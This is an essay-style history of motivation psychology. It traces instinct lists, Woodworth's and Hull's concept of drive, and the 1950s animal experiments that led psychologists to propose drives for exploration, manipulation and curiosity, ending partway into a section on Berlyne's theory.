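# Drives for curiosity, manipulation and competence: how the list grew and what it did to the concept of drive

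## What psychologists meant by a drive, and the instinct lists that came before

In the psychology of motivation, a drive is an internal state that energises behaviour. The usual examples are hunger, thirst, sexual arousal and pain. In the classical account, each arises from a bodily condition. An animal without food, for example, becomes hungry, hunger makes it active, and eating ends the hunger. American psychologists took up the word after 1918, and in the 1940s Clark Hull of Yale made it central to his mathematical theory of learning. Around 1950, experimenters began to report behaviour that did not fit the classical account easily. Well-fed animals with nothing to fear explored, took puzzles apart and worked for the chance to look at something. Several psychologists responded by adding drives for exploration, manipulation and curiosity to the list. Others objected that anyone can name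 a drive for any behaviour, and that doing so explains nothing.

Psychologists and philosophers had first made that objection thirty years earlier, against instincts, and part of the appeal of "drive" was the hope of avoiding it.

### The instinct lists and their critics

William McDougall, a British psychologist, published his *Introduction to Social Psychology* in 1908. He wanted to give the social sciences an account of the basic motives for human action, which he thought were few and inherited. By an instinct he meant an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain kind, to feel a particular emotion on noticing them, and to feel an impulse to act towards them in a particular way. Fear went with flight, and anger with fighting. Herrnstein (1972) explains in *Nature as Nurture* that McDougall let experience change both the objects that set off an instinct and the actions that served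 it, but not the emotion and the striving at its centre. For example, birds on an uninhabited island at first ignore people, but come to flee at the sight of them once they have heard guns.

Robert Woodworth's *Dynamic Psychology* (1918) reproduces McDougall's list of instincts. It has twelve main entries: fear, disgust, curiosity, anger, self-assertion, submission, the parental instinct, the reproductive instinct, hunger, gregariousness, acquisition and construction. The list then adds minor instincts such as crawling, and general tendencies such as imitation and play. McDougall believed that these impulses powered everything people do, including their most abstract thinking. He wrote that without them an organism would lie as still as a steam engine with its fires out.

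Other writers listed many more than twelve instincts. In the early 1920s the American sociologist Luther Lee Bernard, with several assistants, searched about five hundred books and periodicals by some four hundred authors for the instincts they mentioned. In *Instinct* (1924), he put the whole collection at more than five thousand supposed instincts. He counted 2,539 mentions of instincts in the plural, such as "the criminal instincts", and sorted them into 849 types, which he reduced to 325 by merging similar ones. He tabulated instincts in the singular separately. Among these, curiosity was mentioned often, 138 times by 38 authors, and exploring and experimenting a few times. The lists also included the instincts of the lexicographer and a girl's instinct to pat her hair.

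These numbers are evidence of how people used the word "instinct" more than of what any theory claimed. Bernard's sources included novels, travel books and some newspaper articles, and he himself thought that most of the entries were not instincts at all. Even the writer with the longest list he discussed had used only a small fraction of the classes he found. But his survey does show that ordinary usage set no limit on the number of instincts. New authors kept adding entries at almost the old rate, and he remarked that "there seems to be no law of diminishing returns". The list kept growing because, as he saw, most writers named an instinct after the end that an act served, without specifying a stimulus or a movement, and people can distinguish as many ends as they like.

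The attack had begun before Bernard's book appeared. In 1919 Knight Dunlap, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins, accepted that animals inherit reflexes but objected to sorting their acts by purpose. He argued that a lion may make precisely the same movements when chasing a deer as when chasing a female, and that the difference between a "predatory" and an "amatory" instinct then lies only in the classification. In 1921 Zing-Yang Kuo went further and denied that there are any inherited tendencies to action. He cited passenger pigeons that had grown up among ring-doves and tried to mate with them once mature, which he took as proof that animals learn even their sexual preferences. Dunlap replied that Kuo had only given reflexes a new name.

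Kuo's complaint was about heredity, so a psychologist could meet it by showing that some tendency was inborn. Dunlap was complaining about instincts as explanations, and his objection would apply equally to a learned or an inherited "pugnacity". Herrnstein traces Dunlap's complaint in two philosophical papers of 1921. G. C. Field compared instincts with the mental "faculties" of an older psychology, and said that an instinct of gregariousness explains the herding of cattle no better than a faculty for mathematics explains the solving of an equation. C. E. Ayres jokingly proposed an instinct of "belief-in-instincts" to account for the popularity of the idea. Edwin Holt made the best-remembered joke of this kind in *Animal Drive* (1931), where he wrote that the theorist credits a man who twiddles his thumbs with a thumb-twiddling instinct, and a man who keeps them still with an instinct for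 not twiddling them.

Holt's example illustrates circular explanation, in which someone infers a motive from a behaviour and then cites the motive as the cause of that same behaviour. The instinct is supposed to explain why the man twiddles his thumbs, but his thumb-twiddling is the only evidence that he has it. This does not show that the motive is unreal, and the explanation is not circular if an observer can detect the motive independently of the behaviour it explains.

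"Instinct" soon went out of fashion. Herrnstein counted entries in the index of *Psychological Abstracts* under "instinct", "drive", "motivation" and "reinforcement". From 1927 to 1930 there were 113 in all, 68 per cent of them under "instinct". From 1955 to 1958 there were more than 460, and the share under "instinct" had fallen to 8 per cent.

### Woodworth's word from mechanics

Woodworth brought the term "drive" into American psychology in 1918. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, quote him as saying "I got it from mechanics". The drive of a machine is the power that makes it go, and the mechanism is the arrangement of parts that turns that power into a particular result. Woodworth thought psychology had to explain both drive and mechanism. With a baseball pitcher, the question of mechanism is how he judges the distance and coordinates his throw, and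 the question of drive is why he is pitching at all and why he tries harder against one batter than another.

Woodworth then had to explain what an internal drive could be, since in a simple reflex only an outside stimulus drives the muscle. He noted that a nerve centre can stay active after its stimulus has gone, and meanwhile strengthen or suppress activity in other centres. His example was a hunting dog that loses the trail. If the dog were only responding to one scent after another, it would stop when the scent stopped, or follow the trail back. Instead it casts about for the trail and ignores other dogs on the way. Something inside it must therefore still be active, and Woodworth identified this as the reaction of catching the prey, which the first scent had aroused but the dog could not yet complete. He concluded that a drive is "a mechanism already aroused" that stimulates other mechanisms.

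Under this definition almost any mechanism could become a drive, a view that set Woodworth apart from McDougall. McDougall had held that skills and talents stay inactive until an instinct sets them going. Woodworth replied that rivalry may get a child to start singing lessons, but a child without musical talent soon drops out, while a musical one continues out of enthusiasm for the music. He thought that any activity has its own drive when it runs freely and well. He also thought that children and animals naturally explore, manipulate objects and move about. He could find no powerful impulse behind the kicking, cooing and looking about of a fed and rested baby, and saw no need for one.

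Woodworth's original concept of drive thus already covered the behaviour that would later seem to require new drives, but it did so with an open-ended list of native interests. He matched each human capacity, such as those for music, number, mechanical devices and language, with its own interest. His main evidence for an interest was that people become absorbed in the activity. This is some evidence, because absorption differs visibly from dutiful effort, but it comes from the same behaviour that the interest is supposed to explain.

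Most of the experimenters who adopted the word "drive" narrowed its meaning. Young and Brown, in the encyclopedia article *Drives*, describe how psychologists after Woodworth turned from drive in general to particular drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and distinguished them by the bodily and external conditions behind each. John Dashiell wrote in a 1928 textbook, quoted in O'Kelly and Birney's *Motivation*, that the primary drives are "tissue-conditions within the organism" and that even the most refined human interests develop out of them. Woodworth, by contrast, did not think an interest in music had to develop from such drives.

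The narrowing was never complete. Carl Warden, who measured drives in rats, tested an exploratory drive alongside hunger, thirst, sex and maternal behaviour. J. R. Kantor, in *Toward a scientific analysis of motivation*, reprinted a list of drives that has novelty and exploration in the column next to hunger and thirst. Kantor thought the whole vocabulary was a fraud, with "motive" as a new name for "the disreputable instincts". Karl Lashley, the physiological psychologist, had complained in 1938 that psychologists had attacked instinct to get rid of imaginary forces, but had thrown out heredity instead and kept the forces under names such as needs, tensions and desires. Herrnstein largely agrees, and finds McDougall's striving instinct almost intact in later theories of drive. "Drive" was therefore an improvement only if psychologists could do something with it that McDougall could not do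 with "instinct".

### Hull's theory

Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943), which went furthest towards an answer, starts from bodily need. Ryan and colleagues summarise Hull's drives as stemming from four needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. A need is a physiological fact, not yet a drive. Young and Brown point out that some needs affect growth or health but hardly alter behaviour. Others alter it a great deal. Curt Richter found that rats without adrenal glands lose salt in their urine and die within ten to fifteen days, but that with free access to a 3 per cent salt solution they drink several times the normal amount and survive.

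In Hull's theory, a need that affects behaviour does so in two ways. It adds to general drive, or D, a single energising quantity that strengthens whatever responses the situation calls up. (Donald Hebb argued in 1955 that the brain's arousal system gave such a quantity a physical basis.) The need also produces internal stimuli, called drive stimuli, which work like any other cue. A rat can learn to go left when it feels the stimuli of hunger and right when it feels those of thirst. The direction of behaviour therefore comes from cues and habits rather than from D.

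A habit, for Hull, is a learned connection between a stimulus and a response, and its strength grows with rewarded repetition. The strength of the tendency to respond at a given moment, which he called reaction potential, is the product of the two quantities:

reaction potential = D × habit strength

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever, with habit strength 0.6, and to pull a chain, with habit strength 0.3. If D is 1, the reaction potentials are 0.6 and 0.3. If the experimenter withholds food until D is 2, they become 1.2 and 0.6. The hungrier rat makes both responses more vigorously but still prefers the lever.

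Because Hull's formula multiplies drive by habit, raising D from 1 to 2 doubles the gap between the two tendencies, from 0.3 to 0.6. A stronger drive should therefore widen the difference between a well-learned response and a poorly learned one. If drive were added to habit instead, the tendencies would rise from 1.6 and 1.3 to 2.6 and 2.3, and the gap would stay at 0.3. Multiplication also means that when D is zero the product is zero, whatever the animal has learned, so a rat with no drive should not go to the food even if it knows the way.

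Because all needs contribute to D, and D strengthens every habit alike, a second need unrelated to the task should still add vigour to it. Other things being equal, a hungry rat should run faster to food if it is also somewhat thirsty. In Hull's theory, though, thirst could also distract the rat, because it brings its own stimuli and these may call up competing habits. An experimenter who wanted to test D alone had to keep those stimuli from interfering.

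The formula takes habits as given. To explain how animals acquire them, Hull relied on drive reduction, the thesis that an event rewards an animal because it lowers a drive. Food strengthens the response before it by reducing hunger, and the end of a shock does the same by reducing pain. Edward Thorndike had already proposed, in his law of effect, that animals repeat acts that lead to a "satisfier". But if we can recognise a satisfier only by seeing animals repeat the acts that lead to it, the law is as circular as the thumb-twiddling instinct. Drive reduction let Hull predict which events should work as rewards.

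Four is a small number of needs from which to explain a rat's behavior, let alone a person's, so Hull used learning to extend the scheme. In secondary reinforcement, a neutral event that regularly accompanies drive reduction becomes rewarding in its own right, as the click of a food dispenser may for a rat, or money for people. Ryan and colleagues add that the pairing must recur from time to time, or the event gradually loses its power to reward.

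A learned drive, also called a secondary or acquired drive, is aroused by a once-neutral stimulus that has accompanied a primary drive and its reduction. If a rat has received shocks in a white box, the sight of the box can later frighten it even when the current is off. The fear adds to D, which energizes behavior, and getting out of the box is rewarding because it reduces the fear. Followers of Hull could hope to explain ambition or the love of money this way without adding to the list of needs.

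Secondary reinforcement is too easy to use as an explanation, because for any puzzling behaviour someone can imagine a forgotten pairing with food or pain. The requirement that the pairing be renewed offers some protection. An animal that works day after day for something that never again comes with food, water, sex or relief from pain should slow down and stop. If it does not, secondary reinforcement is a doubtful explanation.

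### Hours without food

The short list made this machinery testable because each drive on it corresponded to a condition that an experimenter could set before the animal did anything. B. F. Skinner had worked this way in 1932, outside Hull's theory. He wanted to know why a rat sometimes eats the food in front of it and sometimes does not, and he treated the strength of its eating as a function of measurable conditions such as the time since its last meal. Explaining the rat's behavior by hunger is then no longer circular, because the experimenter can predict its hunger from that time and check the prediction against a separate observation of its eating or lever pressing.

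Warden put an electrified grille between a rat and an incentive, such as food, water or a mate, and counted how often the rat crossed. Experimenters who disagreed about hunger could then settle the matter in the laboratory by comparing hours of deprivation with the number of crossings. Nobody could have settled a dispute about the instinct of the lexicographer this way. Warden's exploratory drive was also harder to test. Crossings towards a new place show that the place attracts the rat, but counting them does not by itself identify a prior condition that made the rat more eager to explore, as an empty stomach makes it more eager to eat.

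In *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), Judson Brown called Hull's conception probably the most useful theory of motivation of the time and knew of no other that had produced so much experimental work, though he allowed that it might prove inadequate or uneconomical. Its usefulness depended on restrictions that Woodworth had not accepted. Anyone proposing a new primary drive had to identify a condition that raised it, a way to vary that condition independently of the behaviour the drive was meant to explain, and, if the drive was also meant to explain learning, an event that lowered it.

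## The experiments that seemed to require new drives, 1930 to 1958

Naturalists had described curious animals long before 1950. Glickman's doctoral thesis at McGill, *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal* (1958), collects observations going back to Darwin. Darwin once left a live snake in a loosely closed paper bag in the monkey house at the Zoological Gardens. Monkeys dread snakes, but one after another they came to peep into the bag. In 1881 the sister of the naturalist George Romanes watched a pet monkey screw and unscrew the handle of a brush, and open and shut a trunk lock, with no apparent reward beyond the activity. Thorndike described a monkey that sat for long periods pulling on a taut wire, presumably to hear it twang. Most later experimenters were studying how animals learn, and a rat that stopped to look into every blind alley was a nuisance. One wrote in 1911 that a rat must overcome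 its timidity and curiosity before it can run a maze automatically. Hunger, thirst and shock were also much easier to control than curiosity.

In experiments of the 1950s, animals learned tasks for the chance to look, handle or explore, which was a problem for Hull's thesis that rewards work by reducing a drive. If a well-fed monkey learned to choose a blue door because it opened on a view, a follower of Hull had to say which drive the view had reduced. He could look for a hidden role for a drive he already accepted, such as fear, or add a new drive to the list.

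### Monkeys with puzzles

Harry Harlow of the University of Wisconsin began with mechanical puzzles. In an experiment he published with Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer in 1950, four monkeys had an assembled puzzle in their cages for 12 days, while four controls had one that was already in pieces. The controls could get used to the parts but could not practise the solution. On days 13 and 14 the experimenters tested both groups on the assembled puzzle. The monkeys that had lived with it had learned to take it apart, although they had received no food, water or social reward for doing so.

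Harlow and his colleagues concluded that monkeys have a manipulation drive and that handling the puzzle was itself rewarding. The monkeys improved with practice, as animals normally do when something rewards them, and they kept taking the puzzle apart long after they had learned how.

After these tests the experimenters introduced food rewards. Popular accounts have made this the best-known part of the study, presenting it as evidence that rewards make performance worse. Glickman, summarizing the Wisconsin puzzle work, wrote more cautiously that food deprivation seemed to interfere with the monkeys' learning, which concerns hunger as much as reward. There were only four trained animals, and all of them got the food last, so the effect of the food is hard to separate from that of hunger or of two weeks with the same puzzle. Hull's theory also allows for such interference, since the stimuli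 of hunger may trigger reaching and grabbing when the puzzle requires a fixed series of moves.

The interference is evidence against one rival explanation, that the monkeys had been working for food all along because they had learned to associate people and their apparatus with meals. If that were true, hunger should have made them work harder and, since they already knew the solution, perform better.

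Harlow next studied how long the interest lasts, in a 1950 paper on learning and satiation with a complex puzzle. Robert Butler, in the encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives*, reports that monkeys will handle such devices repeatedly during a ten-hour session, though how much they do so over several days depends heavily on their earlier experience with the devices. Butler, who had worked with Harlow, thought persistence essential to the argument because a fundamental drive ought to produce strong and lasting behaviour. Ten hours without a reward also gives secondary reinforcement time to weaken, if that is what keeps the monkey going.

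A puzzle is an imperfect test of whether something rewards learning, because a monkey that handles the pieces enough will eventually get them apart, and some of its improvement may come from practice in handling. Harlow and Gerald McClearn avoided this problem in 1954 with a board that held pairs of screw eyes, one red and one green. Only the red ones came out easily, and a monkey that removed one could play with it for several seconds. Within a few sessions the monkeys were reaching for the red screw eyes and seldom touched the green. The only apparent reward for learning which colour to choose was having a screw eye to hold.

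Other experimenters found that mice prefer a lever that moves to one that does not, and that kittens and raccoons will learn a simple maze to reach a rubber ball or some crumpled paper. Infant monkeys handle objects within a few days of birth, and by two or three months they learn simple problems for the chance to do so. If they do this because they have learned to associate handling objects with food, they must have learned it very early. Their age makes that explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because they had already had many meals.

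### Monkeys with a view

In his own experiments, Butler gave monkeys a view of the laboratory instead of a puzzle. In 1953 he placed them one at a time in a dimly lit, opaque box with two small doors, one yellow and one blue. In one arrangement he always left the blue door unlocked, and a monkey that pushed it open could look out for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to push the blue door and ignore the yellow one. Butler and Harlow reported in 1954 that most of them kept opening the door for many hours without flagging. They called the motive a visual exploration drive.

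The monkeys' interest depended on what they could see. Other monkeys always interested them. According to a caption about this work in Macmillan's textbook *Brain Maintenance*, a toy train was a strong incentive and a bowl of fruit a weaker one. This would be surprising if the monkeys were looking out in the hope of food.

Sounds could serve as rewards too. Butler tested monkeys one at a time in a box in a soundproofed room, with a loudspeaker above the box and two levers inside. One lever played 12 seconds of live sound from the room where the other monkeys lived, and the second did nothing. Each monkey came to prefer the lever that played the sound, and when Butler swapped the levers' functions, the monkeys changed their choice.

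In a 1957 experiment, Butler came closer to meeting the requirements Hull's followers set for a new drive. He kept monkeys in an empty, lighted box for two, four or eight hours, with no view out, and then unlocked a small door that opened on the monkey colony. The longer a monkey had been inside, the more often it opened the door. Butler could therefore make the animal respond more by setting a condition in advance, the time it spent without a view. Warden's exploratory drive had lacked such a condition.

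A monkey that has spent eight hours without a view has also spent them alone, confined and with nothing to do, and any of these might make it more eager to open a door. Butler's result is good evidence that some motive grows with time in the box, but weaker evidence that the motive is a need to see.

### Harlow's claim that outside stimuli arouse drives

In a 1953 paper, Harlow argued from the work at Wisconsin and similar experiments on rats that drives can start outside the body. A puzzle or a busy laboratory could arouse a drive in an animal that lacked nothing. He treated solving puzzles, looking out of windows and exploring mazes as the same kind of motivation. He also considered such behaviour strong evidence against drive reduction as a theory of reward, because handling a puzzle or looking through a door does not immediately reduce any bodily need.

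Judson Brown, who defended Hull's general drive, objected to the timing in the first claim. A monkey in Butler's box cannot see the laboratory until it has opened the door, so a drive aroused by that sight cannot explain why it opened the door. Some motive must already have been present, and Brown suggested several. The lack of anything to look at might itself create the drive, which would fit the experiment with two, four and eight hours. The monkey could usually hear people and other monkeys outside, and the noise might excite it. Confinement in an opaque box might make it mildly anxious. Or it might be anticipating the view.

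Hull and his colleague Kenneth Spence had already worked out a theory of anticipation for food. A rat that has often eaten at the end of an alley begins to make small parts of the eating response when it is still some way off. Hull and Spence supposed that these partial responses add a further quantity, K, to general drive:

reaction potential = (D + K) × habit strength

Seeing a familiar alley can therefore make the rat run faster, even if the food stays hidden until the end. Brown thought that a monkey with some experience of Butler's box might likewise make small looking movements before the door opened, and that these could raise its drive. He complained that Harlow had ignored this mechanism, which already allowed outside events to motivate an animal.

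Anticipation may well explain why a trained monkey keeps opening the door to look at a familiar laboratory, but it cannot explain why an animal approaches something it has never met, because the animal has had no chance to learn what to anticipate. Repeatedly finding food in a place makes a rat anticipate it more eagerly, whereas repeated exposure to a new object reduces the rat's interest. The strongest evidence for a new drive therefore had to come from animals' responses to novelty.

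Brown also questioned Harlow's argument against drive reduction. If a confined monkey has a drive to see, then seeing presumably reduces that drive. The reward would still depend on drive reduction, though no longer on the reduction of a bodily need. This is a fair reply to Harlow, but it makes Hull's thesis much less useful. If psychologists can propose a drive to see after finding that monkeys work for a view, and then say that the view reduced that drive, they can no longer use drive reduction to predict which events will be rewarding.

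The anxiety explanation is easier to test. If the view is rewarding because it calms a lonely monkey, alarming sights should not be rewarding. Butler reported in 1958 that monkeys would not learn to open a door to look at a large dog or to hear a recording of a monkey colony under attack. Brown took this as evidence for the anxiety explanation. But a curious monkey that is afraid of dogs would also be expected to avoid looking at one, and the popularity of the toy train is harder to explain as a comfort.

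### Rats that worked to explore

In 1930 Henry Nissen tested whether a rat would accept pain in order to explore. He used an electrified grid, as Warden did for hunger and thirst, and put a Dashiell maze on the far side. The maze is a large open box containing many rectangular blocks, which a rat can wander among by different routes. Some rats crossed, and Glickman calls the results "highly suggestive" but statistically insignificant. *Stimulation Drives* states that rats will cross a charged grid to reach an area with many compartments, but omits that qualification.

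Better evidence came from K. C. Montgomery, who used the same kind of maze as a reward for learning. In 1954 he showed that rats learned to choose the arm of a Y-shaped maze that led to a Dashiell maze. The following year he and Segall found that rats also learned to tell black from white for this reward. Montgomery attributed the learning to an exploratory drive.

The Dashiell maze was an ambiguous reward because it was roomy as well as new. A rat that entered it also escaped a narrow alley and gained space to run. In 1954 Jerome Kagan and Mitchell Berkun found that rats will press a bar to run in an activity wheel, which offers exercise but nothing new to look at. Montgomery's rats might therefore have been learning for the chance to run, or to get out of a confined space.

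Chapman and Levy dealt with this in 1957 by holding the amount of space constant. They concluded that novelty could still reward a rat, which made their experiment the most useful in the group to believers in an exploratory drive. But Brown says the effect disappeared when the rats were hungry, while Glickman says only that it was smaller. Novelty may be a real reward that a stronger need can override, or its effect in this apparatus may have been too weak to persist when conditions changed much.

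The objects may also not have been new to the animals. Brown noted that laboratory food often came in rectangular pellets of about the same colour as wood. A rat that runs up to sniff a small wooden block may be transferring an old habit of approaching food to a similar object. Experimenters could check this by varying the shape and colour of the objects and by choosing animals with known histories, but few had done so.

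Some of the evidence for exploration came from an experiment with another purpose. In 1954, Myers and Neal Miller looked for a learned drive based on hunger, analogous to learned fear, but did not find one. Their rats did learn to touch a door that opened the way to the other side of a two-compartment box, and they attributed this learning to "exploration", a word they put in quotation marks in their title. Young and Brown name Miller among the firm supporters of Hull's account of drive, so he had no obvious wish to add to the list of drives. Here too, the rats may have been attracted by more room and a chance to move.

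### Light as a reward

George Kish used a much simpler reward. In 1955 he reported that mice press a lever more often if each press makes the box brighter. Marx, Henderson and Roberts found the same in rats that year, and Moon and Lodahl found it in monkeys in 1956. These experiments avoided several problems of the maze. The animal stays where it is, so it doesn't gain space or escape from anything, and the experimenter can specify the reward exactly.

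However, a light in a dark box offers little to explore, and after the first few presses it is no longer very new. Later experimenters found that monkeys kept in the dark for up to eight hours pressed more for a flash of light the longer they had been there. Animals pressed less as a session went on or if the box was already bright. This looks more like an appetite for light than curiosity about the surroundings. The effect also varied between species. Turning a light off did not seem to reward rats, but Moon and Lodahl's monkeys would press a bar to turn off a light of moderate intensity. A preference for brightness would explain the rats' behaviour, but the monkeys' behaviour requires something more, perhaps an interest in any change, whether the light goes on or off.

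### Tired of the old or drawn to the new

Rats also vary their behaviour when they have no need to. In 1918 Karl Lashley ran 49 hungry rats in a simple maze with one dead end. On the first trial 25 of them took the correct turn and found food. On the next run only eight of the 25 took that turn again, although the law of effect implies that all 25 should have. The other 17 went to the side they had not yet visited. Lashley suspected that this came from an instinctive tendency to explore, and psychologists came to call it spontaneous alternation.

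Hull had a different explanation, which required neither a new drive nor an interest in new places. He supposed that every response leaves behind some reactive inhibition, a state like fatigue that makes the animal less likely to repeat the response at once. A rat that has just turned left would therefore be less likely to turn left again immediately.

Experimenters had already found reasons to doubt that kind of explanation. In 1934 Wingfield and Dennis offered rats four routes to food. In four runs, 43 per cent of the rats used all four routes, compared with about 9 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. In 1935 Dennis found that fed rats alternate in a maze with no food. An aversion to repeating a turn might explain which way these rats went, but not why they ran at all. Later experimenters made the response more effortful, which should have increased the inhibition, and found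 little or no increase in alternation.

Montgomery in 1952 and Murray Glanzer in 1953 used a cross-shaped maze to test whether rats avoid repeating a turn or returning to a place. A rat starts from the south end, turns right and arrives at the east box. On the next trial it starts from the north end, where a right turn leads west. If it is tired of turning right, it should turn left, back to the east box. If it is avoiding the place it has just visited, it should turn right again. The rats consistently repeated the turn and went to the other box. In 1955 Edward Walker and his colleagues found that the appearance of the arm mattered most, its position in the room less, and the turn itself hardly at all.

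This ruled out Hull's explanation in its original form. Montgomery and Glanzer each had a different one. Montgomery thought the new box attracted the rats. Glanzer thought they had become satiated with the old one, because the longer an animal is exposed to a stimulus, the less likely it is to respond to it. In support, he found that rats detained in the arm they had chosen were more likely to alternate on the next trial, while rats detained outside the maze were usually less likely to. Glickman saw no clear way to decide between the two accounts.

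Butler later described an experiment that he thought settled the question. The experimenter held rats in the stem of a T-shaped maze behind a glass door, through which they could see one white arm and one black arm. He then took the rats out, replaced one arm so that both were white or both black, and let the rats choose. They had seen both colours for the same length of time, so a rat that was only avoiding a familiar colour should have had no preference. Almost all the rats entered the changed arm.

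The experiment is ingenious, but a defender of Glanzer could still explain the result. If the left arm was white and the right arm black, and the experimenter made the left arm black, the rat had already seen black on the right but never on the left. It might have been tired of black on the right and gone left to get away from it. Walker's group had found that exposure to a stimulus reliably affected alternation only if it took place in context, which makes this explanation more plausible. In 1961 Brown still thought that almost all the available experiments fitted either account. The choice mattered for the list of drives because only Montgomery's explanation required a drive to explore.

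### Animals that would not explore

The animals avoided some new things. W. I. Welker reported in 1956 that young chimpanzees would not look at or approach strange objects until after long exposure to them. Butler says that infants retreated to the back of the cage. In 1955, Montgomery's rats were reluctant to leave their home cage for an elevated runway. Given these results, and the refusal of Butler's monkeys to look at the dog, we cannot simply say that novelty arouses a drive to approach.

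The usual explanation was that the same object can arouse both curiosity and fear. William James had proposed this in 1890, arguing that an animal should not be too afraid of a new thing, because it may be useful, or indifferent to it, because it may be dangerous. Darwin's monkeys, which dreaded snakes but kept looking at them, seem a good example. Welker's chimpanzees also fit, because they explored strange objects more as they met more of them, as if their fear was wearing off. In other experiments exploration rose and then fell, which suggests that fear faded before novelty did.

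An explanation with two opposed motives can fit almost any behaviour, unless the experimenter has another way to detect the fear. Butler acknowledged that the argument was somewhat circular, but defended it by saying that experimenters chose situations they had other reasons to think frightening, such as a maze in which a rat had received shocks. This defence is reasonable for shock but less convincing for a strange object in a chimpanzee's cage, where the animal's refusal to approach was itself the main sign of fear.

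### Hunger, and the course of interest over time

If exploration had its own drive, experimenters could try to find out how that drive combined with hunger. Hull's theory implied that a hungry rat should explore more vigorously than a fed one, unless hunger triggered a competing behaviour. The results conflicted. Dashiell had reported in 1925 that hungry rats explored a complex maze more than fed rats, and Adlerstein and Fehrer confirmed this in 1955. Thompson and Broadhurst found little or no effect of hunger or thirst. Montgomery, alone and later with Philip Zimbardo, found that both reduced exploration. Allen's master's thesis, *Exploratory Behavior in a Complex Maze, Under Conditions of Satiation and Deprivation* (1958), started from these disagreements. Experimenters also reported conflicting results for rats that pressed a bar for light, with deprivation making them press more, less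 or about the same.

Adlerstein and Fehrer offered the most promising explanation. The studies in which hunger reduced exploration used the simplest mazes, and those in which it increased exploration used the most complex. This fits a 1953 experiment by Campbell and Sheffield, who kept rats in a cage that registered their movements. In quiet, unchanging surroundings hungry rats moved about less than usual, but when the experimenters introduced lights or sounds, the hungry rats became more active than fed ones. Hunger may therefore make a rat more responsive to what happens around it, rather than simply more active. Butler concluded some years later that deprivation probably does increase curiosity, when experimenters distinguish sniffing and looking from running about.

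Fed animals explored in nearly all of these studies, so the inconsistent results do not revive the idea that exploration is a form of hunger. But because of that inconsistency, hardly anyone could predict how strongly an exploratory drive would act once the animal also wanted something else.

Experimenters had similar trouble explaining how exploration changed over time. If the drive worked like hunger, exploring should gradually satisfy it, and a period without anything new should restore it. Many animals did lose interest within a session and recover some or all of it by the next. In other studies, animals also lost interest from one session to the next. Still others, like Butler and Harlow's monkeys at the window, never lost it. Montgomery found three different patterns in his maze experiments.

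Part of the explanation is again procedural. Welker showed in 1957 that rats free to choose between a new area and a familiar enclosure explored more over time, both within each session and from one session to the next. Rats that he forced into the same area explored less as each session continued. Butler and Harlow's monkeys looked out on a scene that kept changing, so they may never have run out of new things to see. These explanations are sensible, but experimenters arrived at them after seeing the results, and the theory of an exploratory drive had not predicted which pattern would occur.

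### The names by 1958

By 1958 psychologists had proposed at least the following drives to explain behaviour that did not seem to come from hunger, thirst, sex or pain.

| Drive | Who proposed or defended it | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory drive | Warden, Montgomery | Rats cross a charged grid or learn a maze to reach a new place |
| Manipulation drive | Harlow | Monkeys take a mechanical puzzle apart |
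| Visual exploration drive | Butler and Harlow | Monkeys open a door to look out |
| Curiosity drive | Daniel Berlyne, who held that novelty arouses it | Rats spend more time near a new object than near a familiar one |
| Activity drive | Gardner Murphy, Ernest Hilgard | Rats press a bar to run in a wheel |

The names of the new drives closely matched the equipment used to study them. Psychologists who used puzzles proposed a manipulation drive, those who used a box with a door proposed a visual exploration drive, and those who used mazes proposed an exploratory drive. As Glickman observed, most writers simply postulated a drive to suit their results. Experiments with a lever that turned on a light were a partial exception, because several of the experimenters said only that light was a reward.

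Psychologists also had no settled rule for deciding when two kinds of behaviour required two drives. Many separated the activity drive from the exploratory drive because rats that ran a lot in a wheel did not necessarily explore a maze a lot. Glickman thought this arbitrary. Eayrs had shown in 1954 that running in a wheel was also unrelated to movement in a cage that recorded activity, yet nobody had proposed two activity drives. Psychologists commonly attributed both exploring mazes and pressing for light to curiosity, though nobody had shown that the rats that explored most also pressed most.

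Some researchers preferred to merge the proposed drives. Hebb wrote in 1955 of "a sort of exploratory-curiosity-manipulatory drive" and thought it was essentially a tendency to seek varied stimulation. Butler eventually took a similar view of his own experiments. He argued in *Stimulation Drives* that an animal may seek a change in what it sees or hears without wanting to learn anything about it, so the term "curiosity" implies too much. He proposed instead a drive for stimulation and a drive for stimulus change.

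## Berlyne's curiosity drive and the theories of optimal arousal, 1950 to 1966

Daniel Berlyne was a British psychologist who later moved to the University of Toronto. Unlike most psychologists who named new drives, he looked for a cause of curiosity that an experimenter could measure without watching the animal explore. His first candidate, in 1950, was novelty. Experimenters largely control what a laboratory rat has seen, so they can tell in advance which of two objects is newer to it. Berlyne found that rats were more likely to approach and sniff a new object than one they had seen a few minutes earlier.

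According to Wu's *Computational Curiosity* (2015), Berlyne graded an object's novelty by how often the animal had encountered it, how recently, and how closely it resembled other things the animal knew. An experimenter can count the encounters and measure the time since the last one, but resemblance is harder to grade, which is why there were doubts about whether wooden blocks were new to laboratory rats.

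### A drive that exploring reduces

Berlyne built his early theory from Hull's concepts. In this theory, a novel stimulus evokes an unlearned internal response, which Berlyne called curiosity. This response produces a drive that makes the animal look at, sniff or handle the object. Exploring exposes the animal to more of the stimulus, which reduces the drive. Since drive reduction is rewarding, the animal also learns whatever act brought it to the object, such as turning left in a maze.

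Repeated exposure weakens the curiosity response. Berlyne explained this with Hull's account of extinction, in which a learned response fades once its reward stops. Hull held that part of the fading comes from reactive inhibition, which passes with rest, and part from a learned inhibition that lasts. If curiosity fades in the same way, an animal should lose interest in an object during a session, regain some after a rest, and regain less after each later rest.

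The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had seen this sequence in dogs. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of his 1966 *Science* article, describes how one of Pavlov's dogs would stop what it was doing when something unexpected happened and turn its eyes, head and body towards it. When the event recurred at short intervals, the dog gradually stopped turning. It might turn again a day later, but after several such rounds the response was weaker. Rats in a new enclosure behave similarly. This fits the theory, though extinction was also an obvious model for an interest that fades and comes back.

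Berlyne kept drive reduction but changed what a drive does. Unlike Hull's D, the curiosity drive directs behaviour as well as energising it, so it can explain why a rat approaches a new object when it could groom or sit still. Hull's defenders objected to this change.

### What makes a thing interesting

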